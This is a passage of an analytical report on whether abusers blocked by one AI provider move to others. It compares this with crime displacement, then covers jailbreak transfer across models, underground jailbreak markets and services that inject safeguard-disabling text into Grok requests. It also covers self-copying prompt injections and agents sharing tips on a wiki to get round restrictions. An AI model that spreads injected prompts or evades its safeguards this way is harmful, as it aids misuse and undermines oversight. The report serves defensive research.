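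The rise in risk also doesn't show how bans affected the mix of abusers. For example, 33 of 100 banned accounts might be at medium risk or above. If 41 of the 67 low-risk users give up and everyone else returns, 33 of the remaining 59 accounts, or 56%, are at medium risk or above. The share rises exactly as it did in the study, although nobody has become more dangerous. Guru and colleagues believe that the number of hackers using AI is growing, which is a reason to doubt that low-risk users giving up explains the whole rise, but the percentages alone fit either explanation.

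### Giving up, and finishing before the ban

None of these reports describes a person who abandoned a plan after being blocked. This isn't evidence that such people are rare, because a provider can see only that an account has gone quiet. The account looks the same whether its owner lost interest, moved to a competitor or downloaded an open-weight model.

Anthropic may have ended some operations for good by blocking them early. In June 2026 it banned an account being used to build a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for a commercial surveillance company. The system was still being piloted, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used its later stages against real people. But the company could have continued the work on another model, and Anthropic might not know.

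In other cases, the abusers had already built tools they could keep using without another AI company, so it mattered little whether they moved to one after being blocked. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban did not affect it. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had built a simulation toolkit that works offline before it was banned.

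In its section on weapons, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as banning every account it could link to an actor, which "shut down the whole operation". The bans may well have ended the operation on Claude, but they did not necessarily end the rocket programme.

The published cases are therefore misleading in two opposite ways, and nobody knows which error is larger. They overrepresent determined groups, which makes moving and returning look more common than they are among all blocked abusers. They also miss anyone who moved to a service that does not look for misuse or does not publish what it finds, which makes moving look less common than it is.

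### The missing before-and-after data

To estimate the share of blocked abusers who move to a second provider, researchers would need to know how much misuse that provider had before and after the first one blocked them. In a hypothetical example, Provider A introduces a stricter biology filter that stops 200 harmful attempts a week, while Provider B changes nothing and counts the harmful attempts it detects.

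| Attempts detected at B per week | Before A's filter | After A's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 260 |
| Fraud | 1000 | 1100 |

Fraud, which A's filter does not cover, grew by 10%. If biology had grown at the same rate, B would have detected 220 attempts, which leaves 40 that this growth does not explain. If B detects half of all attempts, about 80 of the 200 that A stopped have moved to B, or 40%. If B detects only a quarter, the figure is 160, or 80%. Without a rough estimate of the share B misses, we can learn little from the count about how many attempts moved.

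B could also report the same biology figures if nobody had moved. Suppose B receives 400 harmful biology attempts every week, and A warns it what to look for. If B's detection rate then rises from 50% to 65%, its weekly count goes from 200 to 260. The more the companies help each other detect misuse, the more displacement they will seem to find, unless B also keeps a count using its old detection system. The Kenyan case has the same problem on a smaller scale, because Anthropic found the operation only after OpenAI told it where to look.

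Providers would also need to match the attempts they count to people. If A bans 100 abusers and B recognises ten of them, B should check when those ten first arrived. If seven already had accounts before the ban, only three are new, though the ban may have increased the other seven's use of B. B should also count people instead of accounts where it can. Otherwise the Bangladeshi operator would be counted as 29 abusers, and the reseller with more than a dozen customers as one.

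The companies already have some of what such a study would need. Anthropic recently introduced new filters for work on weapons and powerful explosives. Other providers could compare weapons-related requests in the weeks before and after that change, using an unrelated type of misuse as a control. Anthropic has also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Repeating that kind of search before and after a new filter is introduced would be far more informative than collecting more striking cases.

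Outages and the retirement of old models could also help show whether abusers switch providers, because they cut off all users at once for reasons unrelated to misuse. If known abusers of a retired model soon appear at a competitor, switching is easy for them. The competitor has less to worry about if they instead move to a weaker model from the same company, as the bird flu researcher did.

Even a perfect comparison between providers would miss people who run open-weight models on their own machines, because no company records their requests. To find out whether total harm fell, researchers would have to measure harm to victims using fraud complaints, break-in investigations and computers that police seize from suspects.

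## How much crime moved in cases where it was measured

Nobody has measured how many abusers move between AI providers, but researchers have counted several other kinds of crime before and after they were blocked, and the share that moved varies widely. When a tracking device made some Fords risky to steal in parts of Mexico, thefts of the same models in other states rose by about a fifth of the number prevented. When a darknet market closed, most of its regular customers were trading on another one within five days.

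### A hidden tracker in American cars

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. After a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). Nothing on the outside shows which cars have LoJack, so a thief cannot avoid them the way a burglar avoids a house with an alarm.

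LoJack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and was available in 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt's *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* examines its effect on car theft. Their data cover 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, course slides about the study. Five years after a launch, only about 2% of an area's cars had the device. Car theft still fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after LoJack was introduced. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year.

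A small number of LoJack devices could have a large effect because many thieves sell to "chop shops", workshops that strip stolen cars for parts. If 3% of cars have LoJack, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one car with the device, and its signal leads the police to the whole shop. At 2%, the chance is still 64%. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led police to break up 53 chop shops. In the airline game, this is equivalent to removing a bomb, because thieves who have never touched a LoJack car also lose their buyer.

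People who bought LoJack received less than 10% of its total benefit, and the rest went mostly to other car owners. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more device was as much as 15 times the cost. Thieves do not seem to have moved to other places or other crimes. Car theft also fell in the rest of the state, though by less than in the central cities, and other crimes hardly changed.

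The city figures probably overstate LoJack's effect, because they only compare theft before and after LoJack was introduced. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, points to another cause of falling theft in the same years. In 1986 General Motors began fitting engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without the right key, to the models that thieves stole most. Immobilisers spread across the whole country, so comparing cities with and without LoJack should remove much of their effect. Some would remain if the cities that got LoJack, which had more car theft than average, also had more of those models.

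### The same tracker on cars that thieves could identify

In Mexico, Ford had an exclusive deal to install LoJack free in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004 to study how thieves responded. He compared each group of cars with its own past rather than with cars in other states, because displaced thieves might have changed the theft rate in those states too.

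| | LoJack cars | Same models, other states | Other models, LoJack states | Other models, other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts a year before | 247 | 42 | 3,873 | 824 |
| Estimated change | −119 | +22 | −298 | +42 |
| Standard error | 2 | 5 | 236 | 49 |

Thefts of LoJack cars fell by 48%. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by 52%, but from a much lower level, so the 22 extra thefts offset 18% of the 119 prevented. In the earlier accounting, this corresponds to misuse rising elsewhere while total harm falls.

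That 18% includes only thefts of the same models. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear change in thefts of other models, but his estimates are imprecise. The true change in the LoJack states could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 760 thefts to a rise of about 165, and a rise of that size would cancel the whole gain. He expects little movement to other models because much of the demand is for parts, and a Ford part is no use to someone repairing a Nissan. The sharp rise for the same models fits this explanation. However, an earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of those prevented, so the figure depends on the method of analysis.

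Thefts of the LoJack models rose by 156% in the third of states closest to the programme, up to 320 kilometres away. There was no clear increase in states farther away.

Ford paid for only the first year of the tracking service, and 40% of owners did not renew it. Thieves could not tell which cars still had it. Theft was 51% lower in the first year and 44% lower in the second, so the cars as a group kept most of their protection. Ford ended the programme in 2006 to cut costs. It had hoped to sell more cars, but the models with LoJack did not gain market share.

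### Engine immobilisers and the supply of easy targets

Farrell describes a study by van Ours and Vollaard, who estimated that immobilisers caused at least 60% of the fall in Dutch car theft, or 40% after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. Displacement therefore cancelled about a third of the effect. But the estimate comes from cars built between 1995 and 1998, when thieves could still find plenty of older cars without immobilisers. Twenty years after immobilisers were introduced, almost 90% of Dutch cars had one, and Farrell argues that displacement must have shrunk as easy targets disappeared.

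His American figures fit this account. From 1983 to 1987, before General Motors fitted immobilisers to certain models, thieves took an average of about 9.3 of every 1,000 new cars of those models. From 1989 to 1993 they took 3.9. For comparable models without immobilisers, the rate rose from 4.4 to 4.9 and then fell to 3.9 in 1994 and 1995. Some thieves may have switched to those models for a few years, though car theft nationwide also peaked in 1991.

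In Britain, joyriding largely disappeared after a new device made cars harder to start, but theft for resale or parts did not. This suggests that teenagers gave up, while professional thieves had a reason to learn how to beat the device.

### What reviews of crime prevention find

Criminologists have looked for displacement in many other settings. They have also found the opposite, *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime falls in unprotected places near a protected one. Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd introduced the term in 1994, according to *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*. Diffusion can happen because offenders do not know exactly where the protection stops, or because the protection removes something they need, as LoJack did with chop shops.

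Researchers usually measure either effect by counting crime in the protected area and in a ring of streets around it. Suppose burglaries in the protected area fall from 100 to 60, while burglaries in a similar district elsewhere stay the same. If burglaries in the ring rise from 50 to 58, the 8 extra burglaries equal 20% of the 40 prevented. If they instead fall from 50 to 45, the benefit has spread, and the project has prevented 45 burglaries in total.

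*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for displacement or diffusion, and displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. A check counts as displacement whether one burglary moved or a hundred, so the 26% is not the share of crime that moved. Only 13 studies allowed a comparison of gains and losses, and in those, less crime tended to be displaced than prevented.

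Even these counts are rough. The reviewers recorded any result "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer. Studies that check only nearby streets also miss burglaries that move across town.

Reviews of police work reach similar conclusions. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024), a review of earlier reviews, lists hot spots policing among the most researched policies of its kind. This approach sends extra officers to high-crime locations. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits* reports that displacement is rarely total when police concentrate on small areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* examined 43 studies of larger areas and found that displacement was not common. Offenders in these settings have to travel,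 and they often know one area much better than another.

### Websites that sell attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. A customer needs almost no skill and can switch to another booter by opening an account.

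In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes one that was back among the million most visited websites three days later under a new domain. Its operators had registered that domain in June and kept it in reserve.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a larger operation in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had helped the police rank the targets. In December 2022 the FBI took down 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned.

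Customers were slower to return than the sites. The seized sites had attracted 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but their replacements attracted only about 5,000. Attacks fell sharply too, by every measure that Vu and colleagues had. (The last column converts the results of their statistical model into percentages.)

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before December 2022 takedown | Weekly attacks after | Fall | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
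|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy servers (Hopscotch) | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| Decoy servers (AmpPot) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| A security company, for the type of attack typical of booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Even a steady 30% fall over six weeks would prevent only as many attacks as a complete stop for 13 days. The takedown may have prevented fewer than that, because attacks often dip around Christmas. The second round of seizures had no clear effect.

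Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery in attacks to small new sites, none of which gained much of the market. The biggest surviving booters did not take over the lost business. A researcher who watched only them would have seen almost no displacement, although the total number of attacks was back to normal.

Some customers did not notice the takedown. One, probably a reseller, had software that was still sending attack orders to a seized site months later.

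The police have not closed the market since then either. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a booter that had already lost a domain in 2022. Security experts say it had more than 550,000 users (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

Search advertisements were cheaper and worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police paid for advertisements telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. They probably worked best on casual customers, many of whom wrongly believed that using a booter was legal.

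### Darknet markets

Darknet markets are websites that sell drugs, stolen cards and other illegal goods, reachable only through software that hides users' locations. Customers usually pay in Bitcoin, which records every transaction publicly. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used these records to follow users through 24 market closures between 2011 and 2019. Police raids caused nine of the closures. In twelve, the operators ran off with customers' money, and in the other three they simply shut the market down.

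After a market closed, total trade across all the markets recovered within a mean of nine days and a median of three. Five days after the closure, the number of regular users trading on another market was 85% of the number that would normally have returned.

ElBahrawy and colleagues counted people as migrants to a market only if they had not used it before the closure. This avoids mistaking someone who already used two services for someone who moved, a distinction that the published AI cases rarely allow. However, the method identifies people by grouping Bitcoin addresses, so a customer who returned with a new wallet or paid in another currency would seem to have given up.

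The users who moved had traded more on the closed market, a median of $263 compared with $74 for those who did not move. If half of the users moved and everyone traded the median amount for their group, 78% of the trade would move with them.

On average, 66% of migrants went to a single market in the first week, usually the one with the most trade.

### Sexual deepfakes and the Civitai ban

The closest case to AI services is the making of sexual images of people without their consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracks several websites through a period of new pressure that included the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against such images. Posts and requests on these sites increased, in some cases with newly active contributors, and the growth lasted. The study found no evidence that any of the sites were removing material.

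On one site, posting had started to rise before the new pressure began. Users may have moved early because they expected the pressure, but a general rise in the popularity of deepfakes could also explain the increase. The evidence for movement is stronger on the other two sites, where activity rose only after the pressure began.

Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, banned models that depict real people in 2025. No before-and-after study seems to have counted how many of them reappeared on other sites and how many people then used them. Such a study would be a closer parallel than any of the cases above.

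### Which results carry over to AI services

The following table compares the five cases with usable numbers.

| Case | How offenders could move | Could they see the protection? | Closest substitute | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack, US | To any other car | No | A car that might also have LoJack | No sign of movement; thefts fell |
| LoJack, Mexico | To another state | Yes, from the model and state | The same model | 18% of prevented thefts, counting only the same models |
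| Immobilisers, Netherlands | To an older car nearby | Roughly, from the car's age | Cars without one | About a third of the effect |
| Booter takedowns | By opening a new account | Yes | An almost identical service | Attacks recovered in about six weeks |
| Darknet closures | By opening a new account | Yes | A market with similar goods | 85% of the expected regular users after five days |

AI services have more in common with booters and darknet markets than with cars. Users can open another account in minutes, they know when they have been refused or banned, and several models can handle simple tasks. The low displacement in car theft and street crime is therefore a poor guide to how much misuse would move between AI providers. In Mexico, displacement was strong nearby and faded with distance, but distance doesn't limit switching between AI models.

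The online cases may still overstate how much AI misuse moves to other companies. When a market closes, all its users have to leave, but someone whose request is refused by an AI provider can reword it or return under another name. Closures also remove a supplier that wanted the business. An operator whose booter goes offline will work hard to bring it back, whereas an AI company that bans a fraudster does not want them back. A reseller of stolen AI access is a closer match for a booter, because the reseller can replace a banned account as quickly as a booter replaces its domain.

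The rush to one destination probably doesn't apply to AI misuse either. Darknet buyers and sellers follow each other, so they all gain from choosing the largest market. Someone using AI to write phishing emails gains little from other fraudsters using the same model.

One result that seems general enough to apply to AI is that casual offenders gave up more often than committed ones. Joyriders gave up more often than professional car thieves, small darknet customers gave up more often than large ones, and the booters that returned after the first seizures kept a smaller but more committed group of users. A provider's block will probably stop many people who are only experimenting but few of those who do most of the harm.

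The American LoJack result applies to AI misuse only to the extent that blocked abusers risk more than losing an account, and they usually do not. Thieves who stole cars with LoJack were arrested at three times the usual rate, and the shops they sold to were also at risk.

Car immobilisers give some reason to hope that displacement will shrink as more providers adopt strong safeguards. The comparison is limited, because unprotected cars were eventually scrapped, while a downloaded model will work as well in ten years as it does today.

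For committed abusers who need nothing special from a model, the darknet figure of 85% is a more sensible first guess at the share who would move to another provider than the 18% from Mexico. There is no comparable figure for people who try something once. The 85% excludes the Bitcoin users in the darknet data who made only one transaction, about 38% of the total.

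## Whether a jailbreak found on one model works on others

When jailbreaks carry over easily from one model to another, a blocked abuser can resume faster on another provider's model, and a jailbreak that one provider discovers is more useful for the others to know about.

Early research suggested that jailbreaks found on one model often work on others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched automatically for strings of text that broke open-weight models, and found that the same strings often worked on the commercial chatbots of the time. This still happens. An interview in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that also worked on leading models. An abuser can practise on an open-weight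 model without risking an account.

A jailbreak that works on one model may not work at all on another. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* reports tests of one jailbreak on several companies' models, using 179 harmful requests. It worked on 99.4% of them with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but on only 23.5% when the model reasoned at length before answering. With the newer Kimi K3, the rate was 20% without long reasoning and zero with it. But reasoning made Google's older Gemini 2.5 models less safe. Each figure comes from one run, so small differences mean little, but the differences here are large.

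### FAR.AI's tests of four companies' models

The *AI Security Leaderboard* allows a better comparison because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every company's model. It tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, in two rounds that began on 29 June and 13 July 2026.

FAR.AI started with 67 jailbreak components, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. FAR.AI tested them on harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. It used two screening rounds, of 8 and 24 requests per field, to remove combinations that worked less than half the time. It then tested the rest on 72 requests per field and called a combination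 a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them (54 requests) in at least one field.

| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Among 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

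*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost for Grok was $24 for hacking alone. Of the combinations the tester chose from experience, 77% broke Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones.

The 75% threshold is stricter than it looks. Automated graders decided whether each answer gave real help, but FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If the graders miss that share everywhere, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher than reported.

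Even if none of 1,000 random attempts works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. Claude Fable 5 had also had a serious jailbreak for hacking, which led the US government to restrict the model in June, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The model returned on 1 July with that problem fixed, about two weeks before FAR.AI tested it.

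Still, like FAR.AI's ranking, *Capability is closing the open closed gap* (2026), a monthly comparison by the security company F5, put Claude Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last.

### How much carried over

FAR.AI's totals put a lower limit on transfer between Grok and Gemini, the two weaker models. Of the tester's 500 combinations, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. These add up to 616, so at least 116 must have broken both models, though not necessarily in the same field. At least half of the combinations that broke Gemini therefore also broke Grok, and at least 30% of those that broke Grok also broke Gemini. None of them was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

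At least for this type of jailbreak, someone who learned to break Grok had a fair chance of breaking Gemini with the same method, but almost no chance of breaking the two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, as reliably. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore faced little risk from these jailbreaks and would have gained little protection if Google and xAI had fixed them. FAR.AI found no jailbreak that beat a strong model, so it could not test whether one would also beat the weaker models.

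FAR.AI also measured how much each component added to the success rate. Some components helped on both Grok and Gemini in every field. Others helped with one model or field but made no difference or lowered the success rate elsewhere. The tester had not tailored the combinations to any particular model, so an abuser who did could probably find more that work.

Copying a famous jailbreak word for word is less likely to work, because providers can notice and block a wording much more easily when many people use it. FAR.AI therefore rewrote most of the public material it collected. In its experience, the idea behind a prompt carries over to new wordings and new models, even after the original has stopped working.

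Some providers are slow to block even the original text of a known jailbreak. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time. In 0DIN's *LLM rankings*, which run known attacks against 26 models, 492 of 1,385 attempts (36%) succeeded on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 309 of 1,683 (18%) on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures count single attempts, and many of the attacks may be far from universal, but they show that known attacks can stay useful.

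### The proposed minimum standard

FAR.AI's minimum standard is meant to block the ideas behind jailbreaks as well as individual prompts. A model meets Version 1.0 if no known or easily found variant of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get it to give practical help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence, including separate filters for requests and answers, and monitors that track the model's reasoning and internal activity. A jailbreak that gets past one layer may then be stopped by another.

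Defences in one field do not automatically protect the others. Ten of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

FAR.AI reports that the strongest defences it tested took more than a year to develop. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies also attributes progress to engineering. His team broke every system it tried, but the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were barely harder to break, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. A provider whose model is easy to break therefore can't expect the problem to disappear with its next release.

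Meeting the standard would not make a model secure. Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which take more resources but can work better against strong defences. FAR.AI tested models only in chat, where they could not use tools or carry out tasks, and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. It also tested no open-weight models, which Davies found about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

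FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, and all four models in the July comparison now have successors or newer rivals. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, has more recent figures, which give the chance that a single attempt gets help with a weapon.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
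| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

The gap between Google and OpenAI looks much smaller here than in FAR.AI's tests. That may reflect better safeguards at Google, or only the different measure, since a success rate of a few percent per attempt doesn't show whether one method works on nearly every request.

Gray Swan also runs public contests to collect new attacks. In the November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) broke any model. They had volunteered to jailbreak models for prize money, so a fraudster with no particular interest in jailbreaking would probably do worse without someone else's method to copy.

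Which provider is weakest can also depend on the attack method. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* compares 15 models and ranks them differently for single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1, the success rate was more than 54 percentage points higher for attacks spread over a conversation, while three Amazon models were harder to break that way. An abuser who fails at one company may therefore do better at another with a stronger overall record.

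### One company's discovery, another company's problem

When two models share a weakness, one provider's discovery of it can help or hurt the other, depending on what the first provider does next. Suppose abusers use the same jailbreak 100 times a week on provider A's model and 50 times a week on provider B's. A then blocks it, and 60% of that misuse on A moves to B, which now sees 110 cases a week. In this example, B takes ten weeks to find the problem unless A warns it.

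| | Misuse at B over ten weeks | Misuse at both over ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | 500 | 1,500 |
| A blocks the jailbreak and tells nobody | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| A blocks it and B does so a week later | 110 | 110 |

If A fixes the jailbreak without warning B, misuse at B more than doubles, although total misuse falls. If A warns B, and B blocks the jailbreak within about four and a half weeks, B has less misuse than if A had not fixed it. The example assumes that nobody finds another jailbreak, which is optimistic given how many combinations worked on Grok.

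FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before it published the results, so all of them could learn from attacks on any one model. The companies are also working on a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, described in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

A warning helps less when the models have different defences. Suppose A's filter stops a technique that would otherwise work on its model, and B has no such filter. If B only blocks one piece of text, the abuser will reword it, so B has to build the filter too. That may take months, and the technique still works at B until then. FAR.AI's results for July fit this case better than the case of a single shared flaw, since hundreds of combinations worked on Grok and Gemini but none worked on the two other models.

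### Jailbreaks for sale

Abusers can use jailbreaks that other people have found. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026), from a Russian security company, analyses more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground forums and similar sites. More than 77% of the posts were about getting round the limits of public models, and people shared ready-made prompts. Discussion peaked in December 2025 and January 2026, after several companies had released new models. BI.ZONE thinks the releases caused the peak, which would make sense if old methods often need reworking for a new model.

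Some of this advice explicitly suggests switching to another provider's model. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim. In March 2026, Trim posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude to build a reputation. The guide listed several Chinese models to try when Claude refused, and places to buy stolen or resold access to Claude for $4. By June, Trim was advertising a finished tool that used both Claude and one of the Chinese models to find weaknesses in websites. Trim was still giving away trial access and looking for business partners, so the tool may not have had paying customers yet.

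Other sellers hide the jailbreak from the customer. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that Kriminal, a chatbot for criminals with plans of up to $99 a month, runs mainly on Grok and adds text to every request to switch off Grok's safeguards. The researchers who analyzed Kriminal's code also found Claude named in it but could not confirm that the service used Claude. If xAI blocks the method, Kriminal's operator can look for a new jailbreak or switch every customer to another model at once, as the developer of the life-science platform did. The operator may have chosen Grok because it was the cheapest model to break, as FAR.AI found, or for other reasons, such as the price of using it.

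Much of the "hacker AI" on sale isn't what it claims to be. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the leaked code of one such product found an ordinary open-weight model with instructions to pretend that it had no limits. It mostly retold public articles about security, and about 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid. BI.ZONE found that around 30% of the "uncensored" models on offer were public models with a jailbreak already installed, and the rest were open-weight models that somebody had retrained. The retrained models compete with jailbreaks. For example, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service, as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude.

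People also share jailbreaks without selling them. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, mentions that cells of Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, have trained one another to jailbreak AI models. Such a group can keep a method off public forums, where a provider might see it.

These reports show that people pass jailbreaks on, but they contain little evidence of how well the jailbreaks work. In BI.ZONE's experience, code from a jailbroken model usually contains errors and fails to run, although a skilled programmer can still use parts of it. The trade in jailbreaks probably makes switching providers easier, especially for people with moderate skill, who could not develop a jailbreak themselves but can judge whether one they bought works.

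### Prompts that copy themselves

In every case so far, a person carried the jailbreak from one model to another. In the strictest form of contagion, it would spread without a person's help. This could happen through AI agents, which are models that act for their users, for example by answering email. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read. If the instruction also makes the agent pass the hidden text on, the next agent may obey it and pass it on too.

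In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6, OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated system that looks for attacks, to find prompts that copy themselves, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). In simulated workplaces, the prompts spread through emails, files and chat messages. GPT-Red had the explicit goal of finding such prompts, so the experiments do not show how easily an ordinary attacker would come up with one. The agents that obeyed the prompts ran on GPT-5.5 and the small GPT-5.4-mini, both OpenAI models, so it is also unclear whether such a prompt could pass from one company's agents to another's.

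Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and knew of no real incident when it published the results on 25 September. OpenAI is training its future models to resist such prompts. In the nearest real case, which 凤凰网's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026) retells from Reuters, AI agents used a public wiki to leave one another tips on getting round their restrictions, but the tips did not copy themselves. The prototype in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, is not a self-replicating prompt either, because it is malicious software that uses AI to spread between computers.

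If self-copying prompts appear, they will be the strongest support for the view that one provider's blocking protects the others. Suppose each affected agent sends the prompt to 16 others, eight running on A's model and eight on B's, and 10% of the recipients obey. Each affected agent then affects 1.6 more on average, and the outbreak grows. If A makes its agents immune, that number falls to 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one of B's agents reaches about five agents on average before it dies out. B's customers escape a large outbreak although B has done nothing. A's blocking does not redirect the prompt to B's agents, but the prompt's author might release it again in a company where nearly all the agents run on B's model.

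## Whether another model can do the blocked work

An abuser who cannot get past a provider's safeguards can download an open-weight model instead. The resulting harm depends partly on how well that model does the blocked work, so the model's capability helps determine *r*, the relative harm in the earlier accounting.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a delay, the time since a closed model first matched the open-weight model's current score. By that measure, the best open-weight models are three to seven months behind. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used an index that combines many tests and calculated an average delay of four months for the first part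 of 2026. For hacking alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer delay in October for the best open-weight model on that measure, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Government testers have not found that open-weight models are further behind closed models in hacking than in other skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It was about as good at hacking as a closed model from that February, and about as capable overall as one from the previous December. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the same model lags by four months on short hacking tasks and by nearly seven on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

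How far open-weight models fall short of closed ones depends on both the delay between them and how fast closed models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months, and the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If their doubling time fell to three months, the same delay would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long.

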